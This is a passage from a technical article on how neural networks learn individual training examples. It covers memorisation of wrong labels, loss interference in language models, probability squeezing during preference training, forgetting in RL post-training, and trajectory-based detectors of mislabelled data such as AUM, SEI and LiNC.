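| Noise in the training or test examples | Inspect examples on the canvas or use the recommendations |
| A model that is not expressive enough | Compare accuracy and training dynamics with runs that use other settings |
| An unsuitable learning rate | Compare with runs that use other settings |
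| Too few epochs | Compare with runs that use other settings |
| Vanishing gradients | Look for accuracy and a picture that stay frozen early in training |
| Unbalanced classes | Count the training examples in each class |

The recommendations address only the first cause. The others affect the whole run or a whole class, so there may be no odd example to find. If the learning rate is too high, thousands of dots may jump about at every epoch. A ranking would still put some of them at the top, and a programmer could waste hours inspecting good images.

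For the three causes that require other runs, participants in the user study could open tabs that showed training under different settings, but outside a study the programmer has to train those runs. Training with three alternative learning rates would take under two hours in total with Yang and Dong's ResNet-18, and drawing all three runs with TimeVis would bring the total to about six. It makes sense to look at accuracy curves before drawing anything, because they take almost no extra computation and are often enough to choose a learning rate.

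Too few epochs is the easiest of the three to test, because the programmer can continue training from the last checkpoint. If the existing recordings show many examples still becoming correct in the final epochs, more training will probably help.

Vanishing gradients occur when the gradient shrinks as it passes backwards through the layers, so the early layers barely change. The dots then stay in place and the accuracy stays flat. The same happens if the learning rate is close to zero or the program never applies its updates. The length of each layer's gradient helps to distinguish these causes. It is tiny in the early layers when gradients vanish, but can be normal in the other two cases.

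Counting the examples in each class takes one line of code and no trained network, but it can miss an imbalance within a class. A dataset with 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs looks balanced even if only 20 of the cats are black. The recommendations might reveal this imbalance, because if the network learns black cats late, several of them may appear on the list together. The remedy would then be to add more photographs of black cats rather than change labels.

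It is therefore best to check the class counts and accuracy curves first, and the recommendations once the whole run looks healthy.

### Newer versions and related tools

DeepDebugger's code is now part of a larger project. llmhyy credits DeepDebugger for part of *training-visualizer*'s back end and directs users to a newer version from code-philia, the group behind DynaVis. One script measures the classifier's training and test accuracy, then others train the visualisation model, save the pictures and evaluate them. The user then starts a local server, opens a page in a browser and enters the location of the recorded run.

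Newcomers can download recorded training runs and try the interface without training a classifier. Installation may be difficult because the instructions call for Python 3.7, which stopped receiving security updates in 2023. Building the interface also requires an old version of the build tool Bazel.

In *Latentris*, Puls and Barnett (2026) present a three-dimensional viewer that also computes simple measures from the representations. One is the distance between an example and its class centroid, the average representation of all examples with the same label. They use these measures to describe how well a network separates its classes, but a programmer could also sort examples by them. A cat labelled "dog" should lie far from the dogs' centroid until the network memorises the label. If the programmer computes the distance in the original space, errors in the projection cannot affect the order.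 An unusual but correctly labelled dog would still rank highly, so someone would have to look at the image here too.

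## What trajectories show about how networks learn their data

DeepDebugger looks for examples with abnormal trajectories, so it helps to know what normal ones look like. Per-example records show that classifiers usually learn patterns that many examples share before they memorise wrong labels, and that different networks tend to learn the same examples in a similar order. Later work found that setbacks on some examples often cancel out progress on others, in both classifiers and language models.

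### Common patterns before wrong labels

A large network can fit randomly assigned labels, which raises the question of whether networks simply memorise ordinary data too. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained a simple network 100 times for one epoch each, with new starting weights and a new order of examples every time. They counted how often the network misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it classified many examples correctly in almost every run and many others incorrectly in almost every run. When they replaced the images with random noise, misclassification rates varied between examples no more than chance would predict.

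In longer runs on MNIST and CIFAR-10, between 20% and 80% of the training labels were random. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, then fell as it fitted the random ones. The decision boundaries also became more intricate at that stage, so a tiny change to an image could alter the predicted class for many more held-out images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, slowed the memorisation of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data.

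The usual explanation, described by Pleiss and colleagues, is that updates from correctly labelled and mislabelled images conflict. If 10% of 1,000 truck pictures have wrong labels spread evenly over nine other classes, 900 pictures push the network towards "truck" and about 11 push it towards each of the others. Until the network can tell the individual pictures apart, the 900 outweigh the rest, and it classifies even the mislabelled trucks as trucks. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) describes an early phase like this, in which correctly labelled examples dominate the gradient. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, adds that the gradients of mislabelled examples may partly cancel because they are inconsistent.

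If this is right, networks should memorise errors sooner when the mislabelled images resemble the class they are wrongly assigned to. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) reports evidence for this from versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 relabelled by people. Networks memorised the human errors more easily than synthetic ones. On CIFAR-10, the synthetic errors confused the same classes at the same rates as the human errors, so the difference must come from which images people got wrong. People tend to mislabel misleading or ambiguous pictures, and a network can fit the label "cat" to a dog that looks like a cat without learning much more. This helps explain why random label errors are easier to spot than real ones.

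On some tasks, networks memorise the training data before they learn to generalise. ICLR Blogposts describes a one-layer language model that learns to add two numbers modulo 113, using 80% of the 12,769 possible sums for training. The model fits the training sums early, while its loss on the held-out sums stays high. Many epochs later, the held-out loss suddenly drops to almost zero, a delayed generalisation known as grokking. One explanation is that a part of the network that memorises sums competes with a part that computes them, and dominates at first. All the labels are correct, so learning a sum late in training isn't a sign of a fault.

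### Different networks, similar order

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 copies of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, on ImageNet from different random initializations. At each epoch they calculated the share of networks that classified each image correctly. On each image, either nearly all the networks were right or nearly all were wrong, and images moved from the second group to the first as training went on. If the networks had learned independently and each was right on half the images, about half of them would have been right on a typical image.

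Averaging an image's share over all epochs gives a score that is higher for images that the networks learn earlier. The scores from two sets of 13 ResNet-50s had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, another modern design, and still 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older and much weaker one. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then went on to others. Each score averages over several networks, so two single training runs would agree less closely.

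The similarity in learning order depends on both the data and the type of model. It largely disappeared when Hacohen and colleagues trained networks on artificial striped patches, on points from two overlapping clouds, and on photographs with shuffled labels. AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, learned CIFAR-10 in an order that had a correlation of only 0.35 with the networks' order. When AdaBoost worked from another network's representations instead of pixels, it became much more accurate, but the correlation fell to 0.05.

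Hacohen and colleagues found that the same example can be easy in one dataset and hard in another, so difficulty depends on the dataset as well as the example. They do not explain what makes an example easy. For debugging, their results mean that when an example is learned late, the random seed is seldom the only reason, at least on natural images. Finding out whether the example is mislabelled, rare or blurred takes a separate check.

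### Two runs seen through DVI

Yang and colleagues used DVI to watch late memorisation. They gave 10% of CIFAR-10's images a wrong label and trained a classifier on the dataset. In the animation, correctly labelled examples moved smoothly into the region of their class within the first few epochs. The mislabelled examples stayed in the region of their original class through the early and middle epochs, and near the end of training some moved to the region of their wrong label.

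This fits what Arpit and colleagues had inferred from accuracy curves, and it also shows where the mislabelled examples were before the network memorised their labels. A mislabelled image of a truck stayed among the other trucks until then, rather than drifting between classes. But Yang and colleagues show "representative" examples and do not report how many of the mislabelled images behaved this way or how many correctly labelled ones also moved late.

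They also followed adversarial training, which adds images that someone has altered slightly to make the network misclassify them. The network learns to classify these altered images correctly, usually at some cost to its accuracy on ordinary ones. Over three rounds, the accuracies in percent were:

| Round | Altered images | Ordinary test images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.3 | 92.3 |
| 2 | 67.8 | 90.3 |
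| 3 | 68.8 | 89.9 |

The second round gained about eight points on altered images for each point lost on ordinary ones, while the third gained only two and a half.

DVI shows the trade-off for a single test image, a cat whose ten nearest altered images had the label "dog". Over the three rounds, the altered images moved into the dog region, and the cat image gradually moved with them, out of the cat region. The network seems to have reshaped the boundary to fit the altered images and misclassified the cat as a result. One chosen image cannot establish that this is why test accuracy fell by 2.4 points, a net loss of 240 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. A fuller test would compare all the newly misclassified test images with those still classified correctly, counting how many in each group had altered neighbours from another class.

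### When gains cancel setbacks

In adversarial training, the programmer adds the competing examples on purpose. Ordinary datasets contain competing examples too, and they can keep the average loss flat while individual losses change a great deal. Here is an invented case with four images:

| Image | Loss before | Loss after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane against blue sky | 1.00 | 0.40 | −0.60 |
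| Bird against blue sky | 0.50 | 1.10 | +0.60 |
| Truck | 0.60 | 0.35 | −0.25 |
| Car | 0.20 | 0.43 | +0.23 |
| Average | 0.575 | 0.570 | −0.005 |

The average loss has barely moved, but the probability of the correct label has risen from 37% to 67% for the plane and fallen from 61% to 33% for the bird. If most of the remaining probability is on one rival class, the network has gone from wrong to right on the plane and from right to wrong on the bird, so accuracy hasn't changed either. The average curve would look the same if all four losses had fallen by 0.005.

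Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and recorded the loss of every training image at every step. They picked out the images whose loss had just risen or fallen the most and sorted them into groups by eye. The groups came in pairs that shared a prominent feature but needed opposite predictions from it. For example, a blue background usually means a plane, so relying on it lowers the loss on planes and raises it on everything else photographed against the sky. Similarly, cars and trucks both have wheels and headlights, so using these features to predict one class raises the loss on the other.

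The losses of paired groups swung in opposite directions, by growing amounts, until the overall loss spiked. Most of these experiments updated the weights once per pass over the whole dataset. With ordinary small batches, the swings were less regular, since a batch may contain only one side of a pair, but they were still much larger than in random groups of the same size. In both settings, the loss rose on about half of all training examples at each step, so a single rise in an example's loss is no reason to suspect it.

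Rosenfeld and Risteski propose that the network first settles into a balance between the two opposing groups, as if at the bottom of a valley. As training makes the network more sensitive to its inputs, the valley's walls steepen and each step overshoots to the opposite wall. They tested this by feeding the network a plain block of sky colour. As they had predicted, its class probabilities converged at first and then swung back and forth, mainly between "plane" and the other classes. With a very small learning rate, which should prevent overshooting, the network's response to such features kept growing instead. These are good tests of the proposed mechanism, but the claim that opposing groups cause training instability in general remains a conjecture.

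Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured how much cancelling goes on in language models. Let Δℓ_i be the change in the loss of token i over some interval. They define

average size of change: M = (1/N) Σ |Δℓ_i|

destructive interference: D = 1 − |Σ Δℓ_i| / Σ |Δℓ_i|

D is 0 when all the losses move in the same direction and 1 when the changes cancel completely. The change in the average loss then follows exactly:

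|ΔL| = M(1 − D)

For the four images above, M is 0.42 and D is 0.988, so M × (1 − D) = 0.42 × 0.012, which gives the change of 0.005. If every loss had fallen by 0.005, M would be 0.005 and D would be 0. Anyone who has recorded per-example losses can compute M and D to tell the two cases apart.

Mircea and colleagues trained models with 14 million to 472 million weights. In every model, the loss fell quickly at first and then slowed abruptly after about 5,000 steps, which they call loss deceleration. They measured how much each token's loss changed between step t and step 2t. As improvement slowed, M, the average size of these changes, fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which on its own would make progress 1.5 times slower. D, the fraction of the changes that cancelled out across tokens, rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which on its own would make progress ten times slower. They call the later state zero-sum learning,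 because the model can hardly improve on some tokens without getting worse on others.

This effect was weaker in larger models. After the slowdown, doubling the number of training steps lowered the loss by about 0.9% in the smallest model and 2.4% in the largest. Mircea and colleagues suggest that a model with more weights has more ways to adjust them that lower the loss on some tokens without raising it on others.

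The formula is an identity, so it shows how much of the slowdown is cancellation but not what causes the cancellation. Mircea and colleagues argue that the cause is opposition between the tokens' gradients, because this opposition peaked at the same time as the slowdown and the later loss changes were close to those predicted from the gradients. The overshooting that Rosenfeld and Risteski describe doesn't seem to be the main cause here, since the loss surface became flatter as training slowed. D also gets smaller when measured over more steps, so some of the cancellation is back-and-forth movement that evens out, which the single-step gradient analysis doesn't explain.

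### How one fine-tuning update changes other responses

The examples interfere because they share the same weights. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, work out what a single update does to the model's other outputs. Suppose the model takes one gradient step on an input x_u with label y_u. For any other input x_o, the log-probabilities change by approximately

Δ log π(y | x_o) ≈ −η · A(x_o) · K(x_o, x_u) · G(x_u, y_u)

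where η is the learning rate and π is the model's probability distribution over possible outputs. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. For cross-entropy it is the error vector from the EL2N score, and it sets the direction and strength of the push.
- K measures how far the logits for x_o depend on the same weights as the logits for x_u. It is large for inputs that the model processes similarly.
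- A turns changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities, which have to allow for the fact that the probabilities add up to one.

Training a handwritten-digit classifier for one step on a picture of a 4 raises the probability it assigns to "4" for other 4s. The step also raises that probability slightly for 9s that look like 4s and barely changes it for dissimilar digits. To add up these effects over a whole training run, Ren and Sutherland assume that one example's relative influence on others stays fairly stable. They checked this assumption for digits and for language models, but it is an approximation.

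Ren and Sutherland then fine-tuned several small language models on 5,000 prompts with preferred responses, and tracked the probabilities of many other responses to 500 of those prompts. The preferred responses became steadily more likely. Rephrased versions, which the models never trained on, rose a little at first and then fell. They explain this as two competing effects. Learning a response pulls up the probabilities of similar ones, but probabilities must add up to one, so it also pushes down everything else. The pull weakens as the model fits its training data, and then the push dominates. Sequences of random words, which should get almost no pull, fell from the start.

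More surprisingly, the preferred response to one training prompt also became more likely as a response to a different prompt. Ren and Sutherland suggest that fine-tuning encourages some hallucinations this way, as the model answers one question with material from another. They observed the rise in probability but did not measure how often it leads to a false answer.

### The squeezing effect

Preference training also teaches a model what not to write. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Several groups had noticed that both responses can become less likely during DPO, which raises the question of which other responses become more likely.

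Ren and Sutherland's answer is that it goes to whatever the model already considers most likely. Consider a simplified model that chooses among four responses and whose logits can change independently. One step against a response lowers its logit and raises every other logit in proportion to that response's current probability. With a step size of 1, the probabilities change as follows:

| Response | Before | After a step against D | After a step against A |
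|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| B | 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Penalising D lowers its probability by less than one percentage point, but A's probability rises by more than ten points, mostly because B and C become less likely. If B is the preferred response, it has become less likely even though this step did not penalise it. Penalising A instead makes all the others more likely. Ren and Sutherland call the result of penalising D the squeezing effect. They prove that, in simple classifiers, the penalised output always becomes less likely and the most likely of the others always becomes more likely. The remaining outputs tend to become less likely, especially when the penalised one was already unlikely, but there are exceptions.

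This would explain why DPO often works better on responses the model has just written than on a fixed set from elsewhere. The model gives its own responses fairly high probability, so penalising them squeezes less. All the ordinary responses that Ren and Sutherland tracked became less likely during DPO, while the average log-probability of the text made up of the model's top choice at each word rose from −113 to −63.

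They also tried a remedy based on this explanation. Before DPO, they fine-tuned the model on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely. The probabilities of the other responses then fell more slowly during DPO. ChatGPT, as judge, preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the ordinary method 47% of the time before DPO and 69% after four epochs. With Claude as judge, the figures were 47% and 60%. The improvement supports the explanation, though training on twice as many responses could have helped for other reasons.

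Later work disagrees somewhat about which examples cause the fall in probability. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, attributes it to rejected responses that are too easy. Their loss is already small, but DPO often fails to damp their gradient enough. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, 2025) attributes it to pairs whose two responses are too similar. A score called CHES identifies the training examples that contribute most to the fall, and removing them reduced the harm. Both explanations could be true, since a dataset can contain both kinds of pairs.

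### Prompts that a model solves and then loses

Researchers have recently applied the same kind of tracking to reinforcement learning for language models. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, scores each answer by its reward minus the average reward for that prompt. If all the answers are correct, every score is zero and the prompt contributes no gradient. Updates from other prompts can still change how the model answers that prompt.

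Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, followed a model that answers questions about images. Its validation accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, but the number of questions it had once solved and now got wrong kept rising. When they rechecked training prompts that the model had earlier answered correctly every time, at least one answer was wrong in 269 of 1,275 checks (21%).

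That figure probably overstates the forgetting. Qin and colleagues normally sampled eight answers per prompt, and a model with a steady 97% success rate on a prompt would get at least one of the eight wrong, and so fail the check, 22% of the time. The count of questions once solved and now wrong has a similar problem, because one lucky answer at any earlier check is enough for a question to count as once solved.

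Their experiment with delays is more convincing. Starting from the same checkpoint, they returned to the same prompts either immediately or after 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The longer the delay, the further the model had fallen behind on those prompts. Using about 2% of the training prompts for such reviews raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 60.3% to 64.1%, without requiring the model to write more answers.

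Other studies from 2026 also find that models lose the ability to solve some problems, but not always the same kind of problem. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that prolonged training on hard problems makes models gradually forget easy ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) counts a problem as solvable if at least one of 256 answers is correct. Some problems that became solvable by the second epoch were unsolvable again by the twentieth.

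*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such losses. In its mathematical model, prompts share a set of solution strategies, and training shifts probability between them. Once the strategies have specialised, every update that raises the average success rate must lower the success rate on some prompt. The proof applies to this simplified model and does not establish how large the losses must be in a real network.

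In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) measured the extent of forgetting and tested one cause. For each prompt, they recorded the best success rate so far. The gain attained is the average rise from the starting rate to this best rate, and the unrecovered loss is the average fall from the best rate to the current one. The net improvement is the gain attained minus the unrecovered loss.

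They suspected that forgetting comes partly from the order in which a model meets its data. As the model improves, the prompts that still produce a gradient change, and so do the answers it learns from. To isolate this, they collected the successful answers from a reinforcement learning run and fine-tuned fresh copies of the original model on them, once in the original order and once shuffled. These are the results, in percentage points, for a Llama model with 3 billion weights on programming problems:

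| Order of the data | Gain attained | Unrecovered loss | Net improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.8 | 12.4 | 29.4 |
| Shuffled | 37.5 | 4.3 | 33.2 |

The original order led to higher peaks but more forgetting in all six combinations of model and task, and to a worse final success rate in four of them. Each peak is the best of several noisy measurements, so it tends to be too high, which inflates both the gain before it and the loss after it. But this affects both orders, and the two runs used the same answers and settings, so the comparison is strong evidence that order alone can cause forgetting.

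A real training run cannot shuffle in answers that the model has not written yet, but it can repeat old ones. When Shen and colleagues mixed earlier successful answers into the ordered data, the unrecovered loss fell and the chance of solving a problem within 64 attempts rose in all six cases. The success rate on a single attempt rose in three cases and fell in three, so preventing forgetting also kept the model from learning some of what it would otherwise have learned.

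## Finding mislabelled and faulty examples

Classifiers usually learn common patterns before they memorise wrong labels, so for part of training the network often predicts the correct class for a mislabelled example. A detector can measure how long and how strongly the prediction conflicts with the given label. But predictions for unusual images also conflict with their correct labels for a while, so a useful detector has to distinguish mislabelled examples from hard ones.

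### Area under the margin

Pleiss and colleagues average an example's margin over T epochs and call the result the area under the margin, or AUM:

AUM(x, y) = (1/T) Σ M_t(x, y)

where M_t is the margin at epoch t. With two classes, the margin is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the label. The three invented trajectories from earlier give these margins:

| Example | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | AUM |
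|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, easy | 0.41 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 2.94 | 3.48 | 2.08 |
| B, unstable | −0.85 | 0.85 | −0.41 | 1.39 | −0.20 | 0.16 |
| C, mislabelled | −2.94 | −2.44 | −2.20 | −0.85 | 1.73 | −1.34 |

AUM ranks C lowest, although C's final margin is well above B's. The forgetting count misses C, and the data map places it among the ambiguous examples.

Margins have no lower limit, so they keep falling sharply as the label's probability approaches zero. If that probability falls from 10% to 1%, the example's confidence drops by only 0.09, but its margin drops by 2.4.

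Pleiss and colleagues stop recording just before the first cut in the learning rate, because a lower rate lets the network converge and memorise the remaining examples. Leaving out epoch 5, when the network memorises C's label, lowers C's AUM to −2.11 and barely changes B's. The rankings from networks of different depths and designs had a correlation of 98%, so a small, fast network is probably enough to check the data for a larger one.

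### Using a fake class to set the cutoff

A ranking doesn't provide a cutoff between wrong and correct labels. An AUM of zero is a poor choice, because in CIFAR-100 with 40% of the labels wrong, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had a negative AUM.

Pleiss and colleagues therefore mislabel some examples on purpose. In a dataset of N examples and c classes, they pick N/(c + 1) examples at random and assign them to an extra, made-up class. For CIFAR-10, that is about 4,545 images. These threshold examples have nothing in common that would justify the new label, so the network can only memorise it. Random existing labels would work less well because some would be correct by chance.

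They then train the network, find the AUM that 99% of the threshold examples fall below, and flag all remaining examples at or below that value. They do a second run with different threshold examples to check the images used as threshold examples in the first. Each run stops about halfway, so the two together take about as much computation as one normal run.

The method worked very well when the errors were randomly scattered. At high error rates, at least 90% of the images it flagged were mislabelled, and it found at least 90% of the mislabelled images.

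The cutoff fails when the errors follow a pattern. Suppose 40% of the birds in a ten-class dataset have wrong labels, and the network has learned how often each label occurs but hasn't memorised individual images. The margins would be roughly as follows:

| Bird image | Probability of "bird" | Probability of the given label | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled, errors spread over nine classes | 60% | 4.4% | −2.6 |
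| Mislabelled, all errors are "dog" | 60% | 40% | −0.4 |
| Threshold example in the fake class | 55% | 9% | −1.8 |

A cutoff near −1.8 catches the scattered errors but misses birds labelled "dog". Pleiss and colleagues tested this kind of error by replacing correct labels with the next class in a fixed order. With 20% of CIFAR-10's labels wrong, removing the flagged images cut test error from 23.7% to 10.3%, close to the 9.2% of a network trained only on the correctly labelled images. With 40% wrong, removing them cut error only from 43.7% to 41.3%, whereas training only on the correctly labelled images gave 10.8%.

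### Learned detectors and altered models

AUM uses a hand-designed formula. In *Learning from Training Dynamics* (2023), Jia, Li and colleagues instead trained a second network to detect mislabelled examples. They changed some labels in CIFAR-100 and other datasets, trained a classifier, and recorded the probability it assigned to each example's label at every epoch. They then trained an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one step at a time, to identify the changed labels from these probabilities.

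The resulting detector also worked on other datasets without further training. Few datasets are perfectly clean, and the detector still worked when up to about 20% of the labels in its supposedly clean training data were already wrong.

Jia and colleagues also tested errors that more closely resemble human mistakes. CIFAR-100 has 20 groups of five similar classes, and the researchers replaced correct labels only with wrong ones from the same group. The LSTM was better than AUM at ranking mislabelled images at every error rate. When they analysed its decisions on three mislabelled images, the first half of training mattered more than the second, much as Pleiss and colleagues had assumed. But the LSTM also used the second half, where the probabilities of wrong labels vary more than those of correct ones.

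Yin, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Data Fault Localization for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a tool called DFauLo that works from a finished network instead of training checkpoints. It makes several slightly altered copies of the network, called mutants, and extracts features of each example from them. It turns these features into a score for how suspicious the example is. The idea comes from debuggers for ordinary programs, which change small parts of the code to see which changes affect a failing test.

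Like DeepDebugger, DFauLo revises its ranking after feedback from the user. Yin and colleagues tested it on 26 combinations of fault, data type and network. It beat earlier methods in almost all of them and also found hundreds of real faults, both wrong labels and noisy inputs, in three standard datasets. DFauLo is most useful to someone who has a trained network but didn't save its checkpoints.

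### Entropy and agreement with the label

Another possible warning sign is that the network stays uncertain. Entropy measures this:

H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k

where p_k is the probability of class k. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, tracked it on medical images. On average, entropy fell steadily for correctly labelled images and stayed high for mislabelled ones.

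Entropy was much less reliable for individual images. An ordinary mole labelled as melanoma had almost the same entropy curve as a correctly labelled mole that was hard to classify. The entropy formula doesn't include the label, so it can't show whether the label is the source of the uncertainty.

Li and colleagues therefore give entropy a sign and add it up over training. Their signed entropy integral, or SEI, is

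SEI(x, y) = Σ_t s_t H(p_t)

where s_t is +1 if the prediction at epoch t matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. A mislabelled example should collect mostly negative terms. A hard example with a correct label should start with negative terms and make up for them later. For the three invented trajectories, the totals are:

| Measure | A, easy | B, unstable | C, mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total entropy | 1.83 | 3.08 | 1.84 |
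| SEI | 1.83 | −0.86 | −0.99 |
| AUM | 2.08 | 0.16 | −1.34 |

Total entropy can't separate A from C, because the network's predictions are fairly confident for both, even though those for C contradict its label. The sign fixes this, but SEI barely separates B from C, because confident disagreement has low entropy and so subtracts less than uncertain disagreement. C's first epoch, when the network gives the label a 5% probability, subtracts 0.20, while B's last epoch, at 45%, subtracts 0.69. SEI therefore works best when predictions for mislabelled examples stay uncertain, as they did on average in Li and colleagues' data.

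Li and colleagues also use a fake class to set the cutoff, but they flag every example whose SEI is below that class's average. They tested the method on photographs of skin lesions, scans of the retina and slides of prostate tissue, with 10% to 50% of the labels wrong. They either introduced the errors at random or made them more likely between classes that a previously trained classifier tended to confuse.

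They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged examples that are mislabelled) and recall (the share of mislabelled examples that the method flags). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). These are some of their scores, in percent, for errors based on a classifier's confusions:

| Images and error rate | Entropy without sign | AUM | SEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, 10% | 35.3 | 43.0 | 47.8 |
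| Retina, 10% | 42.9 | 41.4 | 46.6 |
| Prostate, 10% | 51.8 | 61.3 | 73.2 |
| Skin, 50% | 63.7 | 71.4 | 79.9 |
| Retina, 50% | 61.1 | 61.8 | 73.0 |
| Prostate, 50% | 65.9 | 76.5 | 81.9 |

SEI had the best score of the 11 methods in every test. The scores at 50% are less impressive than they look, because flagging the entire dataset would score 66.7% at that rate. Entropy without a sign scored below 66.7% on all three sets of images. At 10%, flagging everything would score only 18.2%, so the scores in the top half of the table are more impressive, even though they are lower.

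Using the whole trajectory also helped. For the prostate images at 50%, SEI scored 81.9% when calculated over the full 150 epochs, 75.3% over the first 50, and between 50% and 57% over 50-epoch windows that started later. Calculating SEI added about 6.5% to the time per epoch.

### Correcting labels during training

A detector can also change what the network learns while training is still under way. Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg (2026), in *LiNC*, give each example a trust value α between 0 and 1, which starts at 1. The network then trains towards a mixture of the label and its own prediction:

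q = (1 − α) p + α y

Here p is the predicted distribution, and y is a vector with 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Training is ordinary when α = 1, and the label has no effect when α = 0.

Gradient descent adjusts α together with the weights. The gradient of the loss with respect to α is

∂L/∂α = −log p_y − H(p)

where p_y is the probability of the label. The first term is the ordinary loss on the label, and the second subtracts the network's uncertainty. If the loss is larger than the uncertainty, trust falls. At epoch 2, the gradient is 0.22 − 0.50 = −0.28 for A, whose trust stays high, and 2.53 − 0.28 = 2.25 for C, whose trust drops. Unlike in SEI, confident disagreement has the strongest effect here.

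When an image is ambiguous, the model's top prediction can differ from the label without lowering trust in the label. For example, if three classes have probabilities of 45%, 40% and 15%, and the label is the second, the loss (0.92) is below the entropy (1.01), so the gradient still favours the label.

After five epochs, LiNC fits three overlapping bell curves to the trust values and uses them to split the examples into groups that it treats as mislabelled, ambiguous and clean. For the next five epochs, it uses the network's own predicted probabilities as labels for the group with the lowest trust. It then replaces those labels with the most likely class and trains normally. The labels in the other two groups stay as they are.

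Moturu and colleagues tested LiNC on ten sets of small medical images with 10% to 50% of the labels randomly wrong. On one set with 20% of the labels wrong, a mislabelled image had lower trust than a correctly labelled one 98% of the time, compared with 87% for AUM. With half the labels wrong, LiNC raised average accuracy at the end of training from 58.8% to 80.2%.

Most of that gain comes from preventing late memorisation. If each run had stopped at its best epoch, LiNC's average advantage over ordinary training across all error rates would have been only 1.3 points. Moturu and colleagues chose the best epoch by test accuracy, which a practitioner couldn't do, but choosing it with a good validation set might provide much of the same benefit.

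LiNC can also do harm, because it always finds three groups, even if hardly any labels are wrong. On one set of tissue images with 10% errors, final accuracy fell from 95.4% to 91.5%. If the network confidently misclassifies a rare but correctly labelled disease, LiNC may replace the right label with the wrong one and then train on it. Moturu and colleagues acknowledge this risk for rare classes and underrepresented patients, and say the method still needs to be tested on real label errors.

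### When a correct label looks wrong

A dog of an uncommon breed may look more like a wolf than like most of the dogs in a dataset. The network then predicts "wolf" for most of training and finally memorises the label "dog", as it would for a wolf mislabelled "dog". If the two examples have the same trajectory, no score based only on the trajectory can distinguish them, whether a person designed the score or an LSTM learned it.

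Ambiguous images cause a different problem. A blurred photograph might show a cat or a dog, and neither label would be clearly wrong. Li and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that each image has a single correct label.

Hard examples often differ from mislabelled ones because other examples eventually help the network learn them. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) uses this difference to keep correctly labelled examples that a simple cutoff on the loss would discard. It tracks how the network's confidence changes and applies a significance test. This works only if another method removes most of the mislabelled examples, because otherwise the network eventually fits them too. Selection must also start after the network has learned the correct labels but before it has memorised wrong ones.

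Confusing the two kinds can substantially increase test error. Pleiss and colleagues compared AUM with INCV, which repeatedly trains on one part of the data and filters the rest. INCV flagged more than a quarter of CIFAR-100, whose labels are mostly correct. Removing those images raised test error from 33.0% to 38.2%.

When the trajectory doesn't show whether an image is mislabelled or just rare, the image's nearest neighbours in representation space can help. If a suspicious "dog" has several other dogs of the same breed nearby, it is probably rare but correctly labelled.

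### Mistakes made by people

In most of these tests, researchers had changed labels at random. Moturu and colleagues, who developed LiLAW, ran one such test on CIFAR-100 with half the labels wrong and measured an AUROC of 0.97 for AUM after three epochs. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

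Human errors tend to involve similar classes or misleading pictures. Li and colleagues' experiments show that a pattern in the errors can by itself make them harder to find. On the skin images with a 40% error rate, AUM's F1 score was 77.7% when the errors were random but 64.5% when they followed a classifier's confusions. SEI's score fell less, from 80.1% to 75.0%. On the prostate images with the same error rate, AUM did slightly better when the errors followed the pattern and SEI did only about one point worse, so the effect depends on the dataset.

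They also tested two datasets with real errors. For chest X-rays, they compared labels taken from written reports with the majority vote of five radiologists. SEI scored 83.6% and AUM 80.3%. The X-ray test excluded images with uncertain labels, which probably made the task easier. On CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 relabelled by people, SEI scored 81.4% and AUM 74.5%. Many human errors can therefore be found from trajectories, at least in ordinary photographs.

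*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) gives the most systematic comparison. It tests detectors on artificial label errors and on three image datasets with real ones. Each method flags as many examples as there are errors, and the paper measures the share of errors that the method misses. No method was best in every test. The most reliable one averages the predicted probabilities over all epochs and then computes the margin from the averages, which is a small variation on AUM.

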